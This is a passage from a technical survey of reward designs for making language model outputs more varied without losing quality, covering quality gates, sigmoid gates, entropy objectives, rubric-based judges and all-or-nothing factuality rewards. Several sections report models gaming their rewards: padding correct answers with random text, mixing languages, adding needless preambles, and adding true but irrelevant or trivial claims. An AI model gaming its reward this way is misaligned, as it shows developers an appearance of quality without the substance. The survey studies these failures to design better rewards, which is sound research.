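With a weight of 10 or more, the ungated sum produced highly varied answers that were nearly always wrong. The gated reward preserved accuracy even at a weight of 100. This is the section's clearest evidence that a threshold protects quality while another term creates the variety. The ablations used two passes through the data. After four passes, the main model reached a distance of 0.482 and a Vendi score of 4.40 on the same held-out prompts. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, it named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the original model.

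Passing the gate didn't guarantee quality by other standards. When the model could write hidden reasoning first, MoDA raised the distance on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts, from 0.258 to 0.800, but the benchmark's quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The sample outputs also suggest that the variety was narrower than the distance scores imply. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

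Preference training can also use a quality threshold, as in Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. DivPO samples many answers to a prompt and pairs them for training. The preferred answer in each pair is the rarest or most unusual one above the threshold, and the rejected answer is a common one below it. If eight sampled poems are three of type A, one B, one C and three E's, and only E falls below the threshold, the preferred poem would be B or C and the rejected one an E. Acceptable poems are never paired with each other, so small differences in their scores don't affect training. Training also doesn't directly make A less likely, although A is rarely the preferred answer.

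In *Forty Shades of Blue*, DivPO raised the embedding distance on held-out conversation prompts from 0.132 to 0.274 and average benchmark accuracy from 62.9% to 66.2%. When generating ideas for scientific papers, it produced more varied answers than MoDA (a distance of 0.233 against 0.176) at equal quality. But with hidden reasoning switched on, it lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 71.7%. A competitor ran these comparisons, so the results may understate what DivPO can do.

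### Short stories with a quality gate

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, come closest to a true "good enough" standard for creative writing. Their quality score is the average of three yes-or-no checks: whether the story follows the prompt, whether it is free of commentary about itself, and whether it is complete. A badly malformed story gets −1. No check measures how good the writing is, so a competent story and a brilliant one both score 1. The training reward is

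quality, if quality is below 2/3

quality + diversity, if quality is 2/3 or more

They considered thresholds of 2/3 and 1 and chose 2/3 using validation prompts, so a story can fail one check and still earn credit for diversity.

A judge model labels every story in a group of ten with one of nine genres, one of three styles and one of three tones, and the reward is higher when the labels are spread evenly. For genre, the ideal is eight genres that appear once and one that appears twice. A story's genre score falls as its genre's count gets further from one or two. If all ten stories are mysteries, each scores 0. If five are, each of the five scores 0.625. If five genres appear twice each, a correction for too many pairs lowers each story's score from 1 to 0.56. A fourth component rewards stories for using different names from the rest of the group. Unlike the filtered distribution, this target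 does not depend on the base model's proportions, and the designers decide in advance which differences count.

Training had two stages. The first exposed the model to 18 million tokens of fiction, which widened the range of its writing but left many stories unfinished. The second used GRPO with the gated reward. All results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 test prompts, with scores on scales from 0 to 1.

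| Model | Quality | Diversity reward | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 0.922 | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| After the fiction stage | 0.742 | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO) | 0.983 | 0.380 | 0.135 |
| Diversified DPO | 0.534 | 0.638 | 0.236 |
| Both stages, gated reward | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.226 |

Human-written stories for the same prompts had an embedding distance of 0.297, so the gated model closed about 60% of the gap between the original model and people. The gated model's diversity score partly measures how well it learned its own reward, because training and testing used the same kinds of label, so human ratings are a better check. Three evaluators rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5, and the gated model scored 4.0 for quality and 3.9 for diversity. DQO, which adds a bonus to the quality reward for how far apart the answers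 in a group are, scored 4.0 and 2.8. Diversified DPO, a form of preference training that favours unusual answers, scored 1.8 and 3.0.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also found a weakness of gating. After the fiction stage, they restored the model's ability to follow instructions by adding back a fraction of its original instruction training. When that fraction was 0.4 or less, the model either never reached the threshold or fell back below it, so it could not keep training for diversity. A gate therefore works only if the model can already produce acceptable answers fairly often. Their main ablation changed the starting model and the diversity measure but always kept the gate, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

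### A sigmoid gate against a raw score

A sigmoid can act as a softer gate. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that multiplies quality by difference:

reward = σ((score − T) / temperature) × average distance from the rest of the group

They set T at −5 and the temperature at 1 for every prompt. They compared this reward with DARLING, Li, Zhang and colleagues' method, which multiplies an answer's raw score by the share of its group that differs from it in meaning.

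The two designs can rank the same pair of poems in opposite orders. If C is at a distance of 0.2 from the rest of its group and A is at 0.3, multiplying distance by the raw score gives C 0.8 and A 0.6, so C ranks higher because of its quality. With a sigmoid and a threshold of 1, C gets 0.19 and A gets 0.22, so A ranks higher because it is more unusual. E's sigmoid factor is only 0.05, so it would rank below both at any distance.

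On NoveltyBench, the original model produced an average of 18.1 distinct answers out of 64 per prompt, the sigmoid version 37.1 and DARLING 20.5. A judge model scored their quality at 90.5, 87.5 and 93.6 out of 100, respectively. The sigmoid version gave up some quality for much more variety, while DARLING, which used raw scores, improved quality but added little variety. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sigmoid gate, because the two methods also measured differences between answers in different ways, and DARLING trained for ten passes through the data instead of two.

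Both methods then received an extra reward for departing from the original model's answers. The sigmoid version's quality fell to 77.3, and its distinct answers dropped slightly to 33.4. Enlarging the training group from 8 to 64 answers lowered these further, to 69.1 and 24.5. Albalak and colleagues also counted only the answers that were good, unlike the original model's and distinct from each other. By this count, DARLING produced 16.4 per prompt and the sigmoid version 7.6, whereas without the extra reward DARLING had produced 1.8 and the sigmoid version 6.0. A gate set too low, or too strong a reward for difference, can remove more good answers than it adds.

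Their own method trains a second model to write a short hint for each prompt, called a primer, and leaves the answering model unchanged. The primer model's reward includes the same sigmoid of quality, multiplied by several measures of difference. The method produced 22.8 answers per prompt that met all three conditions. Because the answering model never trains, it can't drift towards its own common answers. The primer model could still settle on a few kinds of hint, so separate terms reward it for varying its hints. The hints also worked with models not used in training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64, and the quality score from 90.2 to 94.3. The method needs an extra generation step for every answer.

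### Maximising entropy at a required quality

A different design makes variety the goal and quality the condition. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, look for the distribution with the highest entropy whose average score is at least as high as ordinary RLHF would reach. The solution is

probability = exp(λ × score) / Z

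where λ is just large enough to meet the condition. The base model has disappeared from the formula, because nothing in the objective asks the new model to stay near it. A second version, which also limits the KL divergence, keeps the base probabilities but raises them to a power between 0 and 1. This narrows the lead of common answers over rare ones, as differential smoothing does.

This condition applies to the average over all answers, like the constraints of Moskovitz and colleagues, and no individual answer ever counts as good enough. In the sea-poem example, ordinary RLHF at beta = 1 reaches an average score of 3.2. If each kind of poem counts as one option, the highest-entropy distribution with that average has a λ of about 0.7:

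| | A | B | C | D | E | Effective number of acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, beta = 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 3.3 |
| Highest entropy at the same average | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 3.5 |

The change mostly moves probability from A to D, and C still makes up nearly half of the answers. Entropy alone can't remove the preference for C, because each extra point of score still multiplies an answer's odds. If the reward were pass-or-fail, the same formula would make every passing text equally likely, including strange ones, much like the even spread that Lochab and colleagues aim for.

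Pan and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on stored preference pairs. They measured diversity as the average of three scores, for vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure, over 16 answers to each MT-Bench question. On Qwen2.5-7B, diversity was 37.3 before training, 37.0 after ordinary preference training and 38.7 with their main method, which uses entropy. Quality was also slightly higher with their method than with ordinary training (7.92 against 7.90 out of 10). On Llama-3.1-8B, diversity was 39.5 before training, 38.0 after ordinary training and 39.2 with their method. The method's gains over ordinary training were small but consistent. Slocum and colleagues' split penalty gave higher diversity on Qwen2.5-7B, at 40.8, but on Llama-3.1-8B it lowered diversity to 37.2 and quality from 7.67 to 6.71.

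### Ways to be different without being useful

Any reward for diversity gives the model something new to exploit. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, who developed DQO, saw this when they combined a diversity term with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The model learned to give the right answer and then add random text. The added text made each response more different from the others in the group without lowering the outcome reward.

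A quality gate would not have stopped this, since every one of those responses would have passed. The check has to cover the whole response, or something else has to penalise the padding. *Forty Shades of Blue* penalises excessive length, switching languages and formatting faults such as repeating the role label. Without the language penalty, models in some runs mixed languages to make their responses look different, and GLM-4-9B needed a much heavier penalty than the others. GLM-4-9B also learned to open its answers with needless preambles, which the reward model didn't penalise. Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70, and removing the preambles raised it only to about 3.3.

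Pan and colleagues had a related failure when they moved from stored pairs to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply. A wrong answer earns 0 however it is written, so the model could still improve its objective by making wrong answers more random. They stopped this by applying the entropy term only to correct answers, which replaced their constraint on the average with a condition on each answer. Their sample code is stricter and applies the term only when every answer in a group is correct. These are silent groups, where the reward has no effect. With this change, accuracy on a single attempt was about the same as with ordinary training, and the chance of at least one correct answer rose faster with the number of attempts, especially on harder problems.

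Solati Dehkordi and Lampos chose not to use embedding distance as a training reward, partly because a model could exploit it, but they tested it for comparison. With the gate still in place, the average embedding distance between stories rose to 0.230, slightly above the 0.226 of their own design. But more of the stories shared the same style, and the score for variety of style fell from 0.546 after the fiction stage to 0.237, below the original model's 0.291.

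## Quality losses from scoring good and excellent answers alike

The quality checks that Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used give a competent story and a brilliant one the same score. Every capped or pass-or-fail reward ignores some differences in quality, and the sea-poem example shows how much quality this can lose. The table gives the theoretical optimum for four rewards at beta = 0.5, with the reference at 1 and the cap at 2. The last column shows how often a judge would prefer the trained model's poem to the base model's, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

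| Reward | Average raw score | Share of E | Preferred to the base model's poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.7 | 0.002% | 83% |
| Log-sigmoid | 2.8 | 0.2% | 71% |
| Cap | 2.6 | 0.02% | 70% |
| Pass-or-fail | 2.2 | 8% | 65% |

The pass-or-fail reward loses about 0.4 points because the model still writes E 8% of the time, and a smaller beta would recover them. It loses the other 1.1 points because the model writes A, B, C and D in their base proportions instead of writing mostly C. No value of beta recovers those points under a cap or a pass-or-fail reward, and under the log-sigmoid a smaller beta recovers them only by making the model write mostly C again.

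Suppose a judge compares two passing poems, one from the raw-score model and one from the filtered distribution. If the reward model's scores are right, the judge will prefer the raw-score model's poem 72% of the time. If A to D are in fact equally good, the judge will choose each poem about half the time, and readers will lose nothing from the 1.1-point difference. We can't tell from the average score which is true.

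### How judges decide what passes

Many recent methods for open-ended tasks use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria for the prompt. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion. The usual formula for combining the answers, which appears in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights), cut off at 0 and 1

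Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. Suppose a rubric for the sea poem gives a weight of 2 to being about the sea, 1 to being short, 1 to containing a concrete image and −1 to using a cliché. A short poem about the sea with a concrete image and a cliché gets 0.75. A short poem about a mountain with a concrete image gets 0.5, and so does a long, abstract poem about the sea. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticise summing weights because it produces ties like this.

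Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, a sum of yes-or-no verdicts rises in steps and goes flat only when an answer meets every criterion, so the checklist sets the cap. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the judge can instead give one score for the whole checklist, and the baselines use a rating from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows partial credit of 0.5 on each criterion and has the judge call a program to check criteria where possible.

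The strictest design passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, so the chance of wrongly failing a good answer grows quickly with the number of criteria. In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with ten yes-or-no criteria per prompt. Ten annotators checked the criteria and verdicts for 100 prompts and agreed with the judge, o4-mini, 94.8% of the time. If the errors were independent and equally likely on every criterion, an image that truly met all ten would pass all ten only 59% of the time. Under an all-or-nothing rule, GRPO would treat the other 41% as real failures and make them less likely. Feng and colleagues instead averaged the verdicts, which would still give such an image an expected score of about 0.95.

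Agreement is somewhat lower on creative writing. For *R2-Write* (2026), three human experts reviewed language model judges' verdicts on 50 pieces of creative writing and 50 reports. They agreed with 89.3% of the verdicts on creative writing. Because the experts saw the judges' scores and reasoning, they were more likely to agree than if they had scored the pieces without seeing these.

### When a judge gives almost everything top marks

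A threshold only separates answers if some fall below it. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search the web and write research reports. They first had a judge mark each criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied. In about half of cases the total score was close to 1, which made good reports hard to tell from poor ones. Xie and colleagues suspect that a judge tends to give high marks when it has nothing to compare a report against.

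They then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger teacher model, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Nearly every report lost, so nearly every reward was 0. In their final design, the judge reads both reports and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted totals are combined as

score = candidate's total / (candidate's total + reference's total)

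This equals the sigmoid of the difference between the logarithms of the two totals, so it centres the score on a reference much as Preference As Reward does. Xie and colleagues then round the score to five reward levels. A report earns nothing if its total is below about 74% of the reference's, 0.25 from there, 0.5 from 82%, and 0.75 from 90%. A report that matches the reference earns the full reward, and a far better one earns no more.

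Xie and colleagues therefore still capped the reward, but they set the cap at a more demanding standard and gave partial credit for progress toward it. They describe the abandoned designs as preliminary attempts and do not compare models trained with each of the three designs. Their experience is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that a badly placed reference can make the log-sigmoid worse than raw scores.

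Giving every answer the top score would be harmless if the answers really were equally good. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in machine translation by having two strong models score translations one at a time and then in groups. It measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the judge orders correctly. A tie counts as a mistake unless the two translations really are tied. Random scoring gets 40%.

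| Judge | Top marks, scored singly | Top marks, scored in groups | Ranking accuracy, singly | Ranking accuracy, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% | 56% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% | 52% | 68% |

The ranges cover seven test sets, and the accuracies are averages over the six that the judges had not helped to label. Many of the ties were therefore between translations that differed in quality. On a set of difficult idioms and slang, each pair contained an expert's translation and a weaker model's. DeepSeek-R1 ranked 47% of these pairs correctly when it scored the translations one at a time, close to the 45% expected by chance, and 82% when it read them together. Comparison doesn't remove every tie, since Gemini still gave top marks to between a fifth and two fifths of translations when it scored them in groups.

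Yang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter translator on each kind of reward. With single scoring, the rewards came close to their maximum early in training. Translation from Chinese into English still improved about as much as with group scoring, but scores for translation from English into seven European languages fell from 65.7 to 8.2 out of 100, because the model often answered in English. With group scoring, they rose to 83.9. Saturation doesn't fully explain the drop, since a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose scores have no ceiling, also let the translator answer in English, though with much less damage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that group scoring gives a high reward to the best translation in a group even when the whole group is poor.

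Finer scales do not prevent bunching either. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing tasks, using a judge that gave continuous scores against a fixed rubric. The variance of rewards within a group of answers was only 0.0010, and the scores of later answers fell in a narrower band. A continuous score can therefore saturate much as a checklist does.

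Yazdani and colleagues use a model from educational testing that helps to explain why easy criteria stop being useful. It gives the probability of meeting a criterion as

P(yes) = σ(discrimination × (quality − difficulty))

In this model, the information that a verdict carries about quality is proportional to P(yes) × (1 − P(yes)). This product is 0.25 for a criterion that half the answers meet and about 0.05 for one that 95% meet, so the second criterion provides about a fifth as much information. That makes it nearly useless to a developer who wants the best possible answers, but it has served its purpose if the developer wants varied, acceptable answers, provided the verdicts are right.

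### Yes-or-no criteria against graded ones

Feng and colleagues trained one copy of a 3.8-billion-parameter image generator on averaged yes-or-no verdicts and another on averaged continuous scores, keeping the training setting the same. The model scored 76.2% on GenEval before this training, 81.7% after training on continuous scores and 84.7% after training on yes-or-no verdicts. GenEval checks whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

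The yes-or-no version did especially well on prompts that give different colours to different objects (76.5% against 67.3%), and Feng and colleagues say it also improves counting. Because a picture either shows three zebras or doesn't, intermediate scores mostly add noise. They note that finer scores can help with subtle visual qualities such as colour, where an image can improve without its score changing from no to yes.

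Yes-or-no verdicts may also weigh criteria more evenly. Fan and colleagues show that a judge can correctly tell satisfied criteria from unsatisfied ones, but with a much wider gap in scores for some criteria than for others. Averaging the unrounded scores then gives some criteria more influence than their weights imply. Rounding each score to yes or no removes this difference.

The result is weak evidence about flattening the total reward, because an average of ten yes-or-no verdicts can still take eleven values. Feng and colleagues' test of the number of criteria is more relevant. The model scored 78.7% with four criteria, 83.3% with eight, 84.7% with ten and 84.3% with twelve. The four-criterion checklist reaches its maximum soonest and gave a much smaller gain, but it also leaves out things that the benchmark tests. GenEval measures correctness, so it can't show whether yes-or-no verdicts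 would work as well for a poem's rhythm or originality.

### From adequate to excellent

A criterion that every sampled answer meets has no effect on the training update. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, treat this as a fault and replace the criterion. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts from short creative requests, with eight scripts per request. When all eight got full marks on a criterion, another model compared them for remaining differences in quality and wrote a new criterion to replace it. The judge then rescored the eight scripts before the update.

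In one case, all eight scripts covered the elements in the request, so they got equal marks for coverage. The replacement criterion was whether the story's events made sense together. One script got full marks because its ending explained its earlier clues. Another got zero because it revealed that its ghost was really a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained. A threshold based on coverage alone would have rewarded both equally.

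The scripts were scored out of 100 on twelve fixed measures, using 596 requests that the model had not trained on.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed criteria for each request | 72.0 |
| Replacements that reward a desired quality | 74.0 |
| Replacements that penalise an observed flaw | 75.8 |

In this setting, the fixed criteria produced about two thirds of the total gain. Replacing them added the other 3.8 points, which would have been lost by stopping at the original standard. Penalising flaws worked better than rewarding particular strengths, which matches Maura-Rivero and colleagues' finding that most of their transform's benefit came from its steeper penalty for bad answers. A flaw criterion also lets the writer fix the problem in any way, so it should narrow the scripts less than a criterion that describes one good solution, though Tian and colleagues did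 not test this. One of their twelve measures covers how distinctive a script is, but none covers how much scripts for the same request differ from each other.

GPT-5.4 wrote the replacement criteria and also scored the final scripts, which could favour the method. A blind comparison by human readers gives some reassurance. Five computer science doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three students reading each pair. The majority preferred the script from the model trained with flaw replacements in 38 pairs and the one from the model trained on fixed criteria in 13, with nine unresolved. Counting each unresolved pair as half a preference, flaw replacements were preferred 70.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 81%.

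Tian and colleagues also tried the method on general instructions, where the original criteria gave either zero or their full weight and the replacements could give any whole number in between. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model scored 4.04 before training, 4.15 after training with fixed yes-or-no criteria, and 4.26 when some of those were replaced with graded criteria. On WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored from 1 to 10, the figures were 8.22, 8.26 and 8.34. The gain from the replacements can't be credited to grading alone, because they also changed what the judge looked for. Each result comes from a single training run.

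### All-or-nothing rewards for factual answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested an all-or-nothing reward on long answers. A verifier model checks each answer against retrieved web documents relevant to the prompt. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise, however many other claims are right. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a KL penalty and compared this reward with two graded ones: VeriScore, based on the share of claims that the documents support, and a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10.

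| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Overall rating, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward removed the most errors and left general ability about the same. VeriScore removed nearly as many errors from long answers but cut the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained with VeriScore earned reward by adding true but irrelevant statements or by making trivial, general claims. On a smaller 4-billion-parameter model, the all-or-nothing reward again produced fewer errors (37.7% against 46.9% wrong claims in long answers) and a higher AlpacaEval score (43.0 against 38.4).

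On biographies, claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The reward strongly encourages this kind of pruning because an extra claim can never raise an answer's chance of passing. If each claim were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims would have a 4% chance of being free of errors, and an answer with 14 claims would have a 23% chance.

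The same scoring also rewards answers that say very little. At a KL weight of 0.001 in one ablation, the model wrote short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score dropped. A weight of 0.003 kept the answers informative. For short questions, "I don't know" earns the same reward as a correct answer, and the trained model declined to answer 55% of the factual questions in PopQA. It was right on 40% of those it answered, up from 22%. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the base model and the penalty to keep the model writing good answers, because the reward does not rise with more detail or better explanation. The unchanged AlpacaEval score fits this, since training neither damaged nor improved general quality.

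Two further ablations help separate the effect of the yes-or-no scale from that of the verifier. When the same verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles, and results were worse. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 did not solve the problem, because the underlying score was still sensitive to style. A threshold therefore can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing, but the yes-or-no scale reduced the effect of this verifier's biases on training.

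### Telling a real loss from less reward hacking

A lower reward score is a loss only if people would notice the difference, and in one comparison by Yang and colleagues they probably would not. They trained one translation model directly on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation, and another on the group-scoring reward. On difficult English-to-Chinese texts, the first had the higher BLEURT score (68.7 against 67.1), but a language model judge rated the second higher (84.4 against 81.9).

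Li, Chen and colleagues found that reward and quality diverged on creative tasks. They counted known reward-hacking patterns in the answers and had three independent judge models score quality. For writing, training on fixed rubrics raised quality from 54.9 to 56.3–56.5, but the hacking rate rose from 7.7% to about 14%. For roleplay, quality fell from 60.9 to about 60 while hacking became more common. In such a run, a flattened reward that gave up the last part of the reward would have lost little or no quality.

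The paper's method checks the reward every five training steps and can change the criteria, how they are scored or how the scores are combined. The model trained this way scored 57.0 on writing and 65.7 on roleplay, with less hacking than the untrained model. A model trained from the start with the final version of this reward scored lower, at 56.3 and 60.6, so the right standard seems to depend on what the model can do at that point in training.

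Two earlier results fit this pattern. Flattening the reward reduced quality only slightly at Fu and colleagues' best checkpoints. Zhai and colleagues' image sampler improved its scores much less on held-out reward models than on the one used to steer it.

Human ratings of creative writing come closest to showing whether scoring good and excellent answers alike lowers quality, but they don't yet compare stories from models trained on yes-or-no verdicts with stories from models trained on graded scores. Readers liked the stories produced with Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's gate, but the main ablation had no version without it. In Tian and colleagues' human test, both sets of scripts came from methods that used graded criteria.

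A direct test would take pairs of answers to the same prompt that both clear the threshold, match them for length and hide which one scored higher. If the scores are right, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that readers will prefer C to B in 73% of comparisons and C to A in 88%. If readers choose evenly, flattening the reward loses nothing they care about. If the scores are only partly right, and the true gaps between A, B, C and D are half as large as the scores imply, readers would prefer the raw-score model's poems to the filtered ones 63% of the time instead of 72%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference, telling 72% from an even split takes about 40 independent comparisons, and telling 63% from one takes about 115.

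The same readers should also judge some pairs twice, to distinguish those who change their minds from those whose tastes consistently differ. If about a quarter of readers reliably prefer B, a model that writes only C gives them the poem they like less, and its higher average score doesn't show this.
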